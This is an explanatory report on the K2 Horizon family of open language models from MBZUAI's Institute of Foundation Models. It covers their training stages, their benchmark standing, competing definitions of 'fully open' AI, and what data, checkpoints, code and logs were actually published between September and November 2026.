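# The K2 Horizon release: training data, code and intermediate checkpoints

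## What K2 Horizon is and how such a model is trained

K2 Horizon is a family of six language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, announced the family on 3 September 2026. The models range from 0.9 billion parameters, which should fit on a watch, to 375 billion, which needs a server. Many developers let anyone download their finished models. IFM also promised to release the code, training data and methodology behind every model, so that outsiders could inspect, reproduce and adapt the work (MBZUAI, 2026).

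According to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the release allows researchers to "retrace the models' development process and reproduce results". This is Reuters' paraphrase of Eric Xing, the founder of IFM and president of MBZUAI. Reproducing results is much harder than retracing the process because it takes enough computing power to run the training again, in addition to good records. Xing also said the release should show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". A day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing.

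### From first token to finished model

The fullest account of the training is *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a technical report by IFM's own researchers that followed in November. It uses the 375-billion-parameter flagship as its running example.

Training a model means adjusting a very long list of numbers, called its weights or parameters. The flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes. A fixed calculation combines the weights with the text so far to give a probability for each possible next piece of text. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the predictions are worthless.

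The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of a word. The flagship has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and at every position in a training document it assigns a probability to each of them. The loss measures how badly that went. In its usual form, the loss at one position is

$$-\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next; the figure for a whole batch of text is the average. A model that spread its bets evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.4. Towards the end of the first part of its training the flagship's loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent for the right token.

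Training repeats one cycle, called a step. The software takes a batch of text, computes the loss, works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. A step of the flagship's pre-training covered 33.6 million tokens. A training log recorded the loss and other measurements step by step. About every 250 steps, the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, so that engineers could go back if something went wrong. Checkpoints take up a lot of storage, so IFM permanently kept only some of them, usually one for every 5,000 steps. Any checkpoint before the last is an intermediate checkpoint, and developers rarely publish these.

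The **pre-training** stage uses most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge and its general command of language. The flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens over 450,000 steps, in sequences of about 8,000 tokens. The data consisted of web text, program code, mathematics, scientific literature and writing in many languages. Much of it was synthetic, meaning that another model had written it; IFM's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

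With so much riding on one run, IFM settled the main choices beforehand on small models. In those trials the best learning rate $\eta$ fell roughly with the square root of $N$, the number of parameters a model uses for each token:

$$\eta \propto N^{-1/2}.$$

The full-size runs stay close to this. The smallest K2 Horizon model trained at a peak learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-4}$. Scaling that rate to the flagship gives about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, and IFM used $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$. IFM had also planned to use 67 million tokens per step, close to the batch size that the Chinese company DeepSeek chose for its V3 model, but halved that number after trials on three small models. Halving the batch lowered their final training loss by between 2.7 and 5.1 percent. The benefit on validation text was far smaller, at most 1.1 percent, and one of the three models came out 0.1 percent worse.

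After 210,000 steps, IFM changed the mixture of texts to include more from the web and to shift from source code towards reasoning about code. It then continued training from the same weights for another 240,000 steps. Developers usually lower the learning rate near the end of a run so that the weights settle. IFM kept the rate at its peak and got a similar effect by averaging four late checkpoints, spaced 1,500 steps apart. The next stage started from that average.

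**Mid-training** still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. It used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, reasoning, code, examples of instruction following, and agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task with tools. It also extended the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 8k tokens to 32k, then 128k, then 512k (a "k" here is 1,024). About 1.1 trillion tokens were used for training at 32k and only about 0.3 trillion at 512k. Many developers save agent trajectories for the final stage of training. Because IFM introduced them earlier, its mid-training checkpoints are hard to compare fairly with other developers' models. They have an advantage over ordinary base models, which have seen only general text, and a disadvantage against finished models.

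**Post-training** gives the model tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task in an environment, such as a search engine, a sandboxed computer or a simulated user. A verifier scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. IFM trained five versions of the flagship this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention (declining to answer). It then merged the five by combining their weights, which took a few minutes and preserved most of each version's gains. Tests of the merged model revealed weaknesses, for instance with agent software whose format was new to it. IFM addressed these with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate demonstrations. This final round used 330 billion tokens and took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for the RL. Other developers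 more often do SFT before RL.

The remaining work prepared the model for use. It consisted of safety tests, compressed versions for smaller machines, and an add-on named Uno that generates several tokens in parallel. At the launch in September, MBZUAI announced that Uno made generation roughly three times faster, but the later report, *K2-Horizon*, gives a speed-up of at most 2.2 times.

### The six models

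The other five models went through the same three stages with variations. The figures below come from *K2-Horizon*.

| Model | Architecture | Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Pre-training tokens | Context length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9B | Dense | 1.1 billion | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 128k |
| 3.7B | Dense | 5.1 billion | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512k |
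| 7B | Dense | 9.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512k |
| 32B | Dense | 34.8 billion | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512k |
| 36B-A4B | Mixture-of-experts, with MoVA | 37.4 billion | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 512k |
| 375B-A23B | Mixture-of-experts | 379.2 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 512k |

The models' total parameter counts are higher than their names suggest, because the names leave out two large tables in each model that connect its vocabulary to its internal calculations, one for input and one for output. The active parameter counts leave them out too. The tables add little to the flagship's total, but they add 1.3 billion parameters to the 3.7B model, making it about a third larger than its name suggests.

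A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each of these layers in the flagship has 192 experts and uses eight per token, plus one that always runs. As a result, only about 23 billion parameters are active for each token, which is the "A23B" in the model's name. This saves computation but not memory, since all 758 gigabytes still have to be held in memory. The 36B-A4B also applies this idea inside attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens. There, a router selects four of 64 ways to compute the information that each token passes on. IFM calls this Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA).

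The four models in the middle of the table share the same training text and recipe, so researchers can compare them far more cleanly than models from different developers. The 3.7B and 7B needed an extra step at the end because long training on agent tasks had left them prone to repeating themselves in loops. IFM collected examples of this looping, built pairs of preferred and rejected outputs from them, and trained both models briefly on the pairs. The 0.9B differs most, with a smaller vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, and was trained on less than a quarter of the text. Its context window is limited to 128k tokens so that the model fits in a phone's memory.

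### From LLM360 to K2 Horizon

IFM was founded in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Its approach goes back to LLM360, a project that began in 2023 in the same circle of researchers. Cornelißen recalls that LLM360 published training code, data and intermediate checkpoints along with finished weights.

K2 Horizon's direct predecessor is K2-V2, a model in the 70-billion-parameter class that IFM released on 6 December 2025. MBZUAI's *K2-V2* describes it as "360-open", with public weights, data, training details, checkpoints and fine-tuning recipes. Much of K2 Horizon's engineering comes directly from K2-V2, including the method for choosing learning rates, the design of the loss monitor, and the type of server. For K2 Horizon, IFM expanded the scope from a single base model to six models, which it undertook to document from the first step of pre-training to deployment.

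### The flagship among the models of its time

Xing's remark about competitive performance can be checked against scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and combines the results in a single score, its Intelligence Index. On launch day it gave the flagship 47, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) reproduces. That was 30 points more than the model's predecessor but well short of the leaders. A day earlier, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models.

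It is fairer to compare K2 Horizon with other models whose weights can be downloaded, and several of those also scored higher. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B had reached 52 in August, one point behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are much larger than K2 Horizon, at 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, but Qwen 3.8 27B is less than a tenth of K2 Horizon's size.

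IFM's own results look better. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team compared the flagship with four open-weight models from around the same time (GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling) and found that it ranked first or second on most coding and agentic tests. It scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, ahead of all four and of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. On SWE-Atlas-QnA, which asks questions about whole code repositories, it scored 48.4, again ahead of the four. However, IFM chose the models for comparison and did not include Qwen 3.8 27B.

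The K2 Team acknowledges that the flagship's main weakness is expert-level science. It trails on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and on the physics test CritPt. This probably explains part of the gap between IFM's results and the independent score, because both tests count towards the Intelligence Index. In a later version of the index, 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave the two tests a combined fifth of the total weight.

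The score of 47 went out of date almost immediately. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of the index, which added demanding tests of office work and long documents and dropped a science test on which the best models had little room left to improve. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives a newer score of 31 and lists the tests of version 4.3. The model did not get worse, and Raschka (2026) explains in *aa intelligence index* that a difference between scores from different versions may come from the tests as much as from the models. The index is now at version 5.0, but by 2 November only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a total score on it.

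K2 Horizon's 31 is a respectable score in the 4.3 series, where the median for large open-weight models is 18. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot and unrelated to the K2 line, scores 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. K2-V2* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and K2-V2, IFM's model from the previous December, at 10. K2 Horizon is therefore about as far above K2-V2 as it is below GPT-6 Astra.

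## What "fully open" means

Several downloadable models score higher than K2 Horizon, so its importance depends largely on what IFM publishes besides the weights. IFM calls the release "fully open", but the launch materials differed on whether that included the training data. MBZUAI's announcement promised the data. The flagship's model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, promised "training data/recipe", and Cornelißen found the same choice of data or recipes among IFM's other promises. Publishing only a recipe would not give others the data itself, and many disputes about openness in AI concern whether that difference matters.

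### Four definitions

The least demanding standard is open weights. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* classes a model as open weights if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds. People often call such models open source too. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own servers and fine-tune it, but can't find out what data it was trained on. MBZUAI made this complaint about the leading open-weight models, most of them Chinese, when it presented K2-V2.

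The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from October 2024, starts from four freedoms, which are to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. With software, these freedoms depend on having the source code, and OSI decided that with a machine-learning model they depend on having the weights, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model, and "data information". Data information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", with a list of where to get any training data that is public or for sale. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, and it doesn't mention training logs. A developer who wants to call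 weights alone open source must still supply the code and data information behind them.

The data rule caused the most argument. Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, spoke of "differing opinions" and "the occasional heated exchange" in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire (2024). In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, OSI argues that requiring all the training data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche, because laws that let a developer train on data often forbid sharing it, privacy rules protect medical records, and the meaning of "public domain" varies by country. OSI also argues that training data is not equivalent to a program's source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data.

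That argument is a good one about modifying a model but much weaker about studying one, which is another of the four freedoms. A researcher checking whether test questions leaked into the training text needs the text itself.

The Model Openness Framework, first published in March 2024, has three classes instead of a single threshold. According to a presentation by the Generative AI Commons, a community that promotes the framework, the lowest class (III, "Open Model") consists of the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I ("Open Science") adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and intermediate checkpoints. OSI's threshold matches none of the three, because in a checklist based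 on the framework, OSI requires data-preparation code (Class I) but makes evaluation code (Class II) optional.

IFM says that it follows the LLM360 definition, the strictest of the four. Liu, Qiao and colleagues, including Eric Xing, set it out in *LLM360* (2023) when they released the project's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder. They wanted developers to publish the exact pre-training data and the code that processed it, the training code with all its settings, the logs, and every checkpoint saved during training. The checkpoints were to include optimizer states, which are running averages that the training software keeps for each weight and needs to resume a run properly. Without this material, they argued, researchers who want to see how an ability develops must either rely on the finished model or pay to train their own.

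| Item | Open weights | OSI definition | Framework Class II | Framework Class I | LLM360 (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | No | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Data-processing code | No | Required | No | Required | Required |
| Training data | No | Description required; the data itself in some cases | Description only | Required | Required |
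| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Optional | No | Required | All that the developer saved |
| Optimizer states | No | Optional | No | No | Required where they exist |
| Training logs | No | No | No | No | Required |

### Where the definitions disagree

Suppose a developer trains a model on hospital records, describes them thoroughly and shares none of them. The model can still be open-source AI under the OSI definition, but only if the description is good enough for another hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The model can reach Class II at best under the Model Openness Framework, and it does not meet the LLM360 definition.

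The OSI verdict is less clear if the developer could share the data but prefers not to. The definition covers only information about the data, but OSI's FAQ divides training data into four kinds and says that data which anyone may copy, modify and reshare "must be shared". For data that is merely public, or that anyone can buy, the developer need only give full details of where to get it. The common summary that OSI does not require open data is therefore only partly right, since OSI's explanation leaves little room for developers who are able to share their data but choose not to.

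K2 Horizon is a harder case because, for mid- and post-training, IFM published the data pipelines but not the data they produced. The K2 Team states in the opening inventory of *K2-Horizon* that outsiders can regenerate this data with the released code. The code is more useful than a written description because outsiders can run it. But the pipelines use other language models to write tasks and solutions, and a web search service to find material, so another run would produce the same kind of dataset with different text.

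How much that matters depends on the purpose. A working pipeline may be more useful than its old output to someone building a new model, since it can produce more data or be applied to a new subject, but it is a poor substitute for that output in an audit.

The definitions also differ on whether a pipeline can stand in for the data. Class I of the framework calls for datasets, so a pipeline alone falls short. When Liu and colleagues compared 16 models, they accepted "reconstruction scripts" in place of the pre-training data, which is more lenient than their own summary of the definition suggests. However, a script that downloads and merges existing documents can reproduce the same documents, while a pipeline built on a language model will not. Under OSI's explanation, the answer depends on whether IFM may legally share the pipeline's output. IFM did share trillions of tokens of synthetic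 pre-training text, so synthetic origin alone does not prevent sharing. Some of the later data incorporates other people's code and office files, which might prevent it.

The third hard case is a model trained partly on data that someone else hosts. OSI allows this if the developer says exactly where to find the data, though it acknowledges that links break and datasets disappear. K2 Horizon's pre-training mixture contains many such datasets, including large web collections from NVIDIA. IFM names them and says which parts it used, but does not redistribute them.

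LLM360's 2023 model, Amber, was also trained entirely on text from existing corpora, such as RefinedWeb, StarCoder and C4, but Liu and colleagues merged and shuffled them, cut the result into 360 pieces and published those. Anyone could see which text the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next. With K2 Horizon, an outsider has to collect the missing parts from their hosts, and those parts may have changed since training.

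### K2 Horizon by its own standard

The K2 Team writes that the release "follows the LLM360 definition of open source", which is fair for the code and logs. The inventory lists 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. It also covers stages that the 2023 definition did not mention, because Liu and colleagues focused on pre-training.

The checkpoints match the definition less closely. The 2023 definition called for every checkpoint that the developer saved. IFM saved some 1,800 during the flagship's pre-training alone, which together would have filled nearly 1.4 petabytes, and it published 68 for all stages. LLM360 had already moved away from publishing every checkpoint as its models grew. Amber came with 360 checkpoints, and the 65-billion-parameter K2 with 140, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Each K2 Horizon model has between 36 and 70. The inventory lists no optimizer states,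 so training resumed from a published checkpoint would probably differ somewhat from IFM's run.

K2 Horizon departs furthest from the definition in its data. IFM published 21.6 terabytes of pre-training text but left out its multilingual collection and the datasets hosted by others. The data used later in training is arguably outside the scope of the 2023 text, but it is harder to exclude under the 2025 restatement, where the LLM360 team listed fine-tuning recipes and datasets among the things it releases.

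OSI will not decide this, because it reviews licences and legal terms, not individual AI systems. When volunteers tested its definition on existing models, Amber, CrystalCoder, Pythia, T5 and Ai2's OLMo passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI described these results as a learning exercise, not certifications.

### Comparison with other open releases

Two outside projects rate openness, and neither has a published score for K2 Horizon. The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, includes K2-V2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, but it was last updated on 27 August 2026, a week before K2 Horizon came out. K2 Horizon is not in the top fifteen on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*. The fifteenth model scores 83, so Artificial Analysis has either not rated K2 Horizon or given it 83 or less.

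Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to 18 points: six for its weights and their licence, six for its data, and six for its methods and code. The data score is the average of separate scores for pre-training and post-training data. Artificial Analysis converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100. A model whose developer releases freely licensed weights and discloses nothing else gets six points, which converts to 33.

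The table shows K2 Horizon's inventory beside the ratings of its predecessor and three other open releases: Olmo from the American institute Ai2, Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, and NVIDIA's highest-ranked Nemotron model.

| | K2 Horizon | K2-V2 | Olmo 3.1 32B | Apertus 70B | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Pre-training data | Much of it shared, the rest described | All shared | All shared | All shared | Substantial part shared |
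| Post-training data | Pipelines only | All shared | All shared | All shared | Substantial part shared |
| Training code | All stages | End-to-end code or guide | End-to-end code or guide | End-to-end code or guide | End-to-end code or guide |
| Checkpoints and logs | 380 checkpoints, logs of 58 runs | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Openness Index | No published score; 78 to 86 by the same rules | 89 | 89 | 89 | 83 |

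K2 Horizon's score is a range because the rules can be read in two ways. A strict reader would give it two points out of three for access to the pre-training data, one for access to the post-training data, and no licence points for post-training data that IFM did not share. The total would be 14 points, or a score of 78. A lenient reader would count datasets hosted elsewhere as shared, and data that outsiders can regenerate as substantially shared. If K2 Horizon also got the one data-licence point that each of the other four models has, it would reach 15.5 points, or a score of 86.

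K2 Horizon ranks below K2-V2, a model about a fifth of the flagship's size, on either reading. IFM published the actual fine-tuning conversations for K2-V2. The K2 Horizon release covers far more of the development process but gives less access to the finished data.

The index gives no points for intermediate checkpoints or logs, and the European index has no category for them either. These set the LLM360 approach apart from an ordinary open release, so an index that counted them would probably score K2 Horizon higher. It would also help some competitors, such as Ai2, which publishes intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo models.

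NVIDIA scored lower for data, but IFM built a sizeable part of K2 Horizon's pre-training mixture from datasets that NVIDIA had published for Nemotron. Sharing much of a large collection in usable form can help other people's training more than sharing all of a smaller one.

### Is it the largest fully open release?

The headline of MBZUAI's announcement refers to the "largest fully open AI models in history", and the text to "the largest fully open model release in AI history". Neither was true of the flagship on the day of the announcement in IFM's own sense of "fully open", because its intermediate checkpoints, data and training code were not yet out. The model card said that they "will be released". The claim is better judged by what IFM had listed by November.

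Pythia, a 2023 family of research models from EleutherAI, is a larger release than K2 Horizon if "largest release" refers to the number of checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each of its model sizes, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, while K2 Horizon has 380 in total, though its files are far larger.

The claim about model size is stronger. The flagship has more than five times as many parameters as Apertus 70B and more than ten times as many as Olmo 3.1 32B. It is also more than twice the size of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022. BLOOM is the largest model that Liu and colleagues credited on all seven of their points, which include data, checkpoints and optimizer states.

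Nemotron 3 Ultra is the difficult case. NVIDIA gave its size as about 500 billion parameters when it announced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025. MBZUAI could exclude it because NVIDIA shares only part of its data, but that rule would also exclude K2 Horizon. If partial data and working pipelines are enough, Nemotron 3 Ultra is a serious candidate for the title, provided that NVIDIA disclosed as much about it as about the model that Artificial Analysis rated. IFM's best argument would be the logs and the checkpoints from every training stage, which the LLM360 definition requires and a typical open-weight release lacks.

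## What was published in September and what followed by November

On 3 September, developers could only partly verify the claims made about K2 Horizon, although MBZUAI's announcement said that every model "is released fully open" and Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab, said that developers could "verify every claim we make along the way". Weights for all six models were available on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, but most of the material needed to check the training came later. IFM first listed all of that material in its technical report of 16 November.

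### The model cards at launch

Every model on Hugging Face has a card, a page where its developer describes it. IFM was more careful on its September cards than MBZUAI was in the announcement, but the cards were inconsistent. On the cards for the flagship and the 36B-A4B (*K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*), IFM promised to release the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code later. On the 7B's card (*K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF*), it described the checkpoints as released and the data and code as public. The table summarizes five of the cards.

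| Model | Weights at launch | Intermediate checkpoints | Training data and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 375B-A23B | Final | Promised | Promised |
| 36B-A4B | Final | Promised | Promised |
| 32B | Stage one only | Promised | Promised |
| 7B | Final | Described as released | Described as public |
| 0.9B | Final | Two named | Promised |

On 4 September, Cornelißen noticed that the 7B's model card differed from the flagship's. The difference between the 7B's card and the 36B-A4B's is harder to explain, because IFM trained both models on the same pre-training text, which could not be public for one and unpublished for the other.

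IFM may well have been right about the 7B's checkpoints. The 7B's card listed labels for loading the model as it stood at the end of earlier training stages. *K2-Horizon-0.9B-GGUF* gave two such labels for the smallest model, both from mid-training. So a few intermediate checkpoints of the small models were probably available at launch, while those of the three largest models were not.

Some of the software was also unfinished. MBZUAI said the models were available immediately through vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models on servers. But IFM's instructions for running the 0.9B model had users build vLLM from source code with a proposed change added.

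### The unfinished 32B

IFM released the 32B before its training was complete. It called the model "Stage1" in *K2-Horizon-32B-Stage1-FP8* and noted that the final checkpoint was still to come. MBZUAI left this out of the announcement and described the 32B as "among the most capable dense models for local hosting".

IFM's own scores didn't support that description. On the 32B's model card, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B beat the stage-one version on eight of nine tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Qwen scored 79.8 and the stage-one 32B scored 36.6, lower than the 39.1 scored by K2 Horizon's own 7B.

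The early version also made comparisons within the family misleading. In September the 36B-A4B scored higher than the 32B on eight of the nine tests that appear on both cards, so a reader could have concluded that the sparse design was clearly better. In November the K2 Team wrote only that the 36B-A4B nearly matched the 32B, so the finished 32B had evidently caught up.

IFM did not say when the finished 32B model replaced the Stage 1 version. The finished model had appeared by 16 November, when the K2 Team listed its final weights. It probably appeared after 9 September, because a page saved that day still labelled an outsider's compressed copy, *K2 Horizon 32B MLX 4bit*, as Stage 1.

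The 3.7B and 7B may have changed as well. The K2 Team notes that some of their November scores come from later checkpoints, which IFM trained further to stop the models from looping. Anyone repeating a September experiment would therefore need to check which version they have. On the 7B's card, IFM advises users to specify an exact version when reproducibility matters.

### Was the training data missing?

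On 4 September Cornelißen followed the model cards' links to two datasets, K2-Horizon-Pretrain-Data and K2-Horizon-Midtrain-Data. Both links returned HTTP 401, the error for unauthorised access. Hugging Face returns this error to anonymous visitors both when a dataset is private and when it doesn't exist. Neither dataset was among the 17 that IFM had made public.

IFM was, however, already uploading pre-training data under other names. A copy of its *Pretrain-Behaviors* page saved on 4 September includes a preview of the text. A copy of its *SFT-Reasoning* page saved a day earlier describes the dataset, but Hugging Face had found no data files in it. That page also lists the same five datasets that the K2 Team listed in November, with the same number of subsets in each.

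Cornelißen was right that the links failed, but some of the pre-training data was probably public on the day of the check. The preview shows that Pretrain-Behaviors contained some files, but not that all 8.37 terabytes were there. IFM gives no upload dates, so the full collection could have been completed at any time between the check and 16 November.

The mid-training link is a different matter, since the November inventory has no mid-training dataset under any name, only the pipelines for making one.

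### The November inventory

The K2 Team opens its report with a list of everything released, and each entry links to a public page. The table shows the breakdown of models, checkpoints and logs.

| | 375B-A23B | 36B-A4B | 32B | 7B | 3.7B | 0.9B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of final weights, in gigabytes | 758 | 75 | 70 | 18 | 10 | 2.2 | 933 |
| Checkpoints | 68 | 69 | 69 | 70 | 68 | 36 | 380 |
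| Training runs with logs | 8 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 11 | 11 | 58 |
| Quantized builds for servers (FP8, NVFP4) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Quantized builds for llama.cpp (GGUF) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Builds for Apple computers (MLX) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Uno adapter | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |

The checkpoints take up far more space than anything else. If each is as large as the final model, the 380 come to about 64 terabytes, roughly three times the size of the published training data. The flagship's checkpoints make up more than 50 terabytes of that. A user can load a single checkpoint by its label without downloading the rest.

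A quantized build stores each weight in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. The K2 Team counts 23 builds, including some full-precision copies for Apple computers. It counts each model's GGUF files as one build, although they come in six levels of compression. GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. At launch, IFM's GGUF files for the 32B, 7B and 0.9B models kept the weights at their original 16-bit precision, so they saved no memory. IFM's *K2-Horizon-32B-GGUF* also directed users to a modified copy of llama.cpp, because the standard version did not yet support the models.

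Making a compressed version of a model requires only its weights, so outsiders did not have to wait for IFM to do it. An outside conversion of the 32B for Apple computers takes up about 18 gigabytes, down from about 64. IFM still had no Apple build of the 32B in November.

The training data totals 21.6 terabytes in five datasets:

- Pretrain-Behaviors, 8.37 terabytes
- TxT360-v2, 5.29 terabytes
- Math-Reasoning, 4.46 terabytes
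- Code-Reasoning, 3.28 terabytes
- SFT-Reasoning, 159 gigabytes

All five are pre-training data, despite the name of the last one, which refers to text in the style of fine-tuning examples.

The K2 Team counts 17 code repositories, but its list has 18 entries. One entry, a method for merging weights, may share a repository with other code. Ten entries are for making data, and the rest are for training, evaluating and running the models.

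The 58 logs probably don't cover every step of development either. The K2 Team says it has no logged duration for the training that stopped the 3.7B and 7B models from looping, or for the first round of RL for the 0.9B model.

IFM hosts the models and datasets on Hugging Face and the code on GitHub. The training logs are on Weights & Biases, a service for recording training runs, at an address belonging to the cloud company CoreWeave. The launch cards linked to the GitHub account MBZUAI-IFM for the modified llama.cpp, but the November inventory uses the account ifm-ai, so links from September may be out of date.

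### What outsiders have confirmed

Outside evidence is good for the weights and thin for almost everything else.

| Item | When it appeared | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final weights except the 32B | 3 September | IFM and outside observers |
| Final weights of the 32B | By 16 November | IFM only |
| Pre-training data | Some by 4 September, all five datasets by 16 November | IFM; Hugging Face's preview shows some of the text |
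| Intermediate checkpoints | A few probably at launch, 380 by 16 November | IFM only |
| Training logs | By 16 November | IFM only |
| Code, including the data pipelines | By 16 November | IFM only |
| Finished mid- and post-training data | Not in the November inventory | IFM's own statement |

Cornelißen examined the configuration files of all six models, which list details such as context length, and found that each model had 151 to 220 downloads a day after the launch. The most recent outside check comes from Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows downloadable models. Its *IFM K2-Horizonシリーズ向け推測デコーディング適応器Uno-Plus公開* (2026) reported on 6 December that IFM had added new adapters, called Uno-Plus, for the 7B, 3.7B and 0.9B. The site also covered new adapters for the flagship and the 36B-A4B that day.

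Like the original Uno, these adapters speed up generation. The base model checks every token they draft, so the output stays the same. For the 7B, IFM reports a 2.4-fold speed-up for a single request and a 1.47-fold speed-up for 64 simultaneous requests. Local Model Watch took these figures from IFM's card, so its article is not independent evidence of the adapters' speed. The article is evidence that IFM is still adding to its Hugging Face account, but it provides none about the logs or the code.

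The items that only IFM vouches for are still fairly credible. The K2 Team's counts for checkpoints, runs and data add up to its totals, and a false entry would be easy to expose because anyone can follow a link to see whether the material is there. Checking whether the checkpoints load correctly or the code runs would take more work.

### Did the headline run ahead of delivery?

On 4 September, Cornelißen judged that IFM had announced more than it had delivered but had not deceived anyone. Cornelißen advised anyone choosing K2 Horizon for its reproducibility to wait for the data or check its status themselves.

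In the first two days, the Express Tribune carried the Reuters report that the release included training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, and the French site Goodtech wrote in *K2 Horizon* (2026) that IFM was delivering all the code, data and weights under a free licence. Neither claim was true at the time, as IFM's own card for the flagship showed. Goodtech's claim was still wrong in November, because IFM had not published all the data.

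In IFM's defence, it had published the full inventory 74 days after the announcement, and some of the material sooner. The flagship's card was accurate about what was missing, so a careful reader could tell on the first day what had not been released.

The delay mattered most in the first weeks, when reporters were repeating MBZUAI's claims and users were deciding whether to adopt the models. Liu had invited developers to verify those claims, but they could not yet do so for the flagship. File size doesn't explain the ten-week delay. At one gigabit per second, a modest speed for a data centre, 64 terabytes takes about six days to upload. IFM may have needed the time to clean up code or clear data for release, which would have been a good reason to announce the weights first and give a date for the rest.

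The criticism of the announcement is therefore justified, although the November release addressed most of the concerns behind it, except for those about the finished data from mid- and post-training. Working pipelines arguably satisfy the promise on IFM's cards of data or a recipe. They don't satisfy the announcement's unqualified promise or replace the mid-training dataset that the cards linked to.

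## The training data: what is in it and what is missing

The five datasets that IFM had published by November contain roughly half of the text it used to pre-train the K2 Horizon models. Most of the other half comes from collections hosted by other organisations, chiefly NVIDIA. The rest is multilingual text that IFM did not republish. These proportions are estimates, because the K2 Team gives sizes and shares for many groups of data but does not say how much of the text is public in total.

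### The five datasets

The token counts below add up the figures for the parts of each dataset that the K2 Team describes.

| Dataset | Size | Contents | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TxT360-v2 | 5.29 terabytes | Web pages, papers and reference works, some with added questions | About 1.9 trillion, plus question-answer text |
| Math-Reasoning | 4.46 terabytes | Solutions, study guides and dialogues | 3.3 trillion |
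| Code-Reasoning | 3.28 terabytes | Programming tasks and solutions | At least 1.9 trillion |
| SFT-Reasoning | 0.16 terabytes | Instructions with checkable requirements, and conversations as plain text | 0.12 trillion |
| Pretrain-Behaviors | 8.37 terabytes | Plans, analyses and other texts written from retrieved documents | At least 3.2 trillion |

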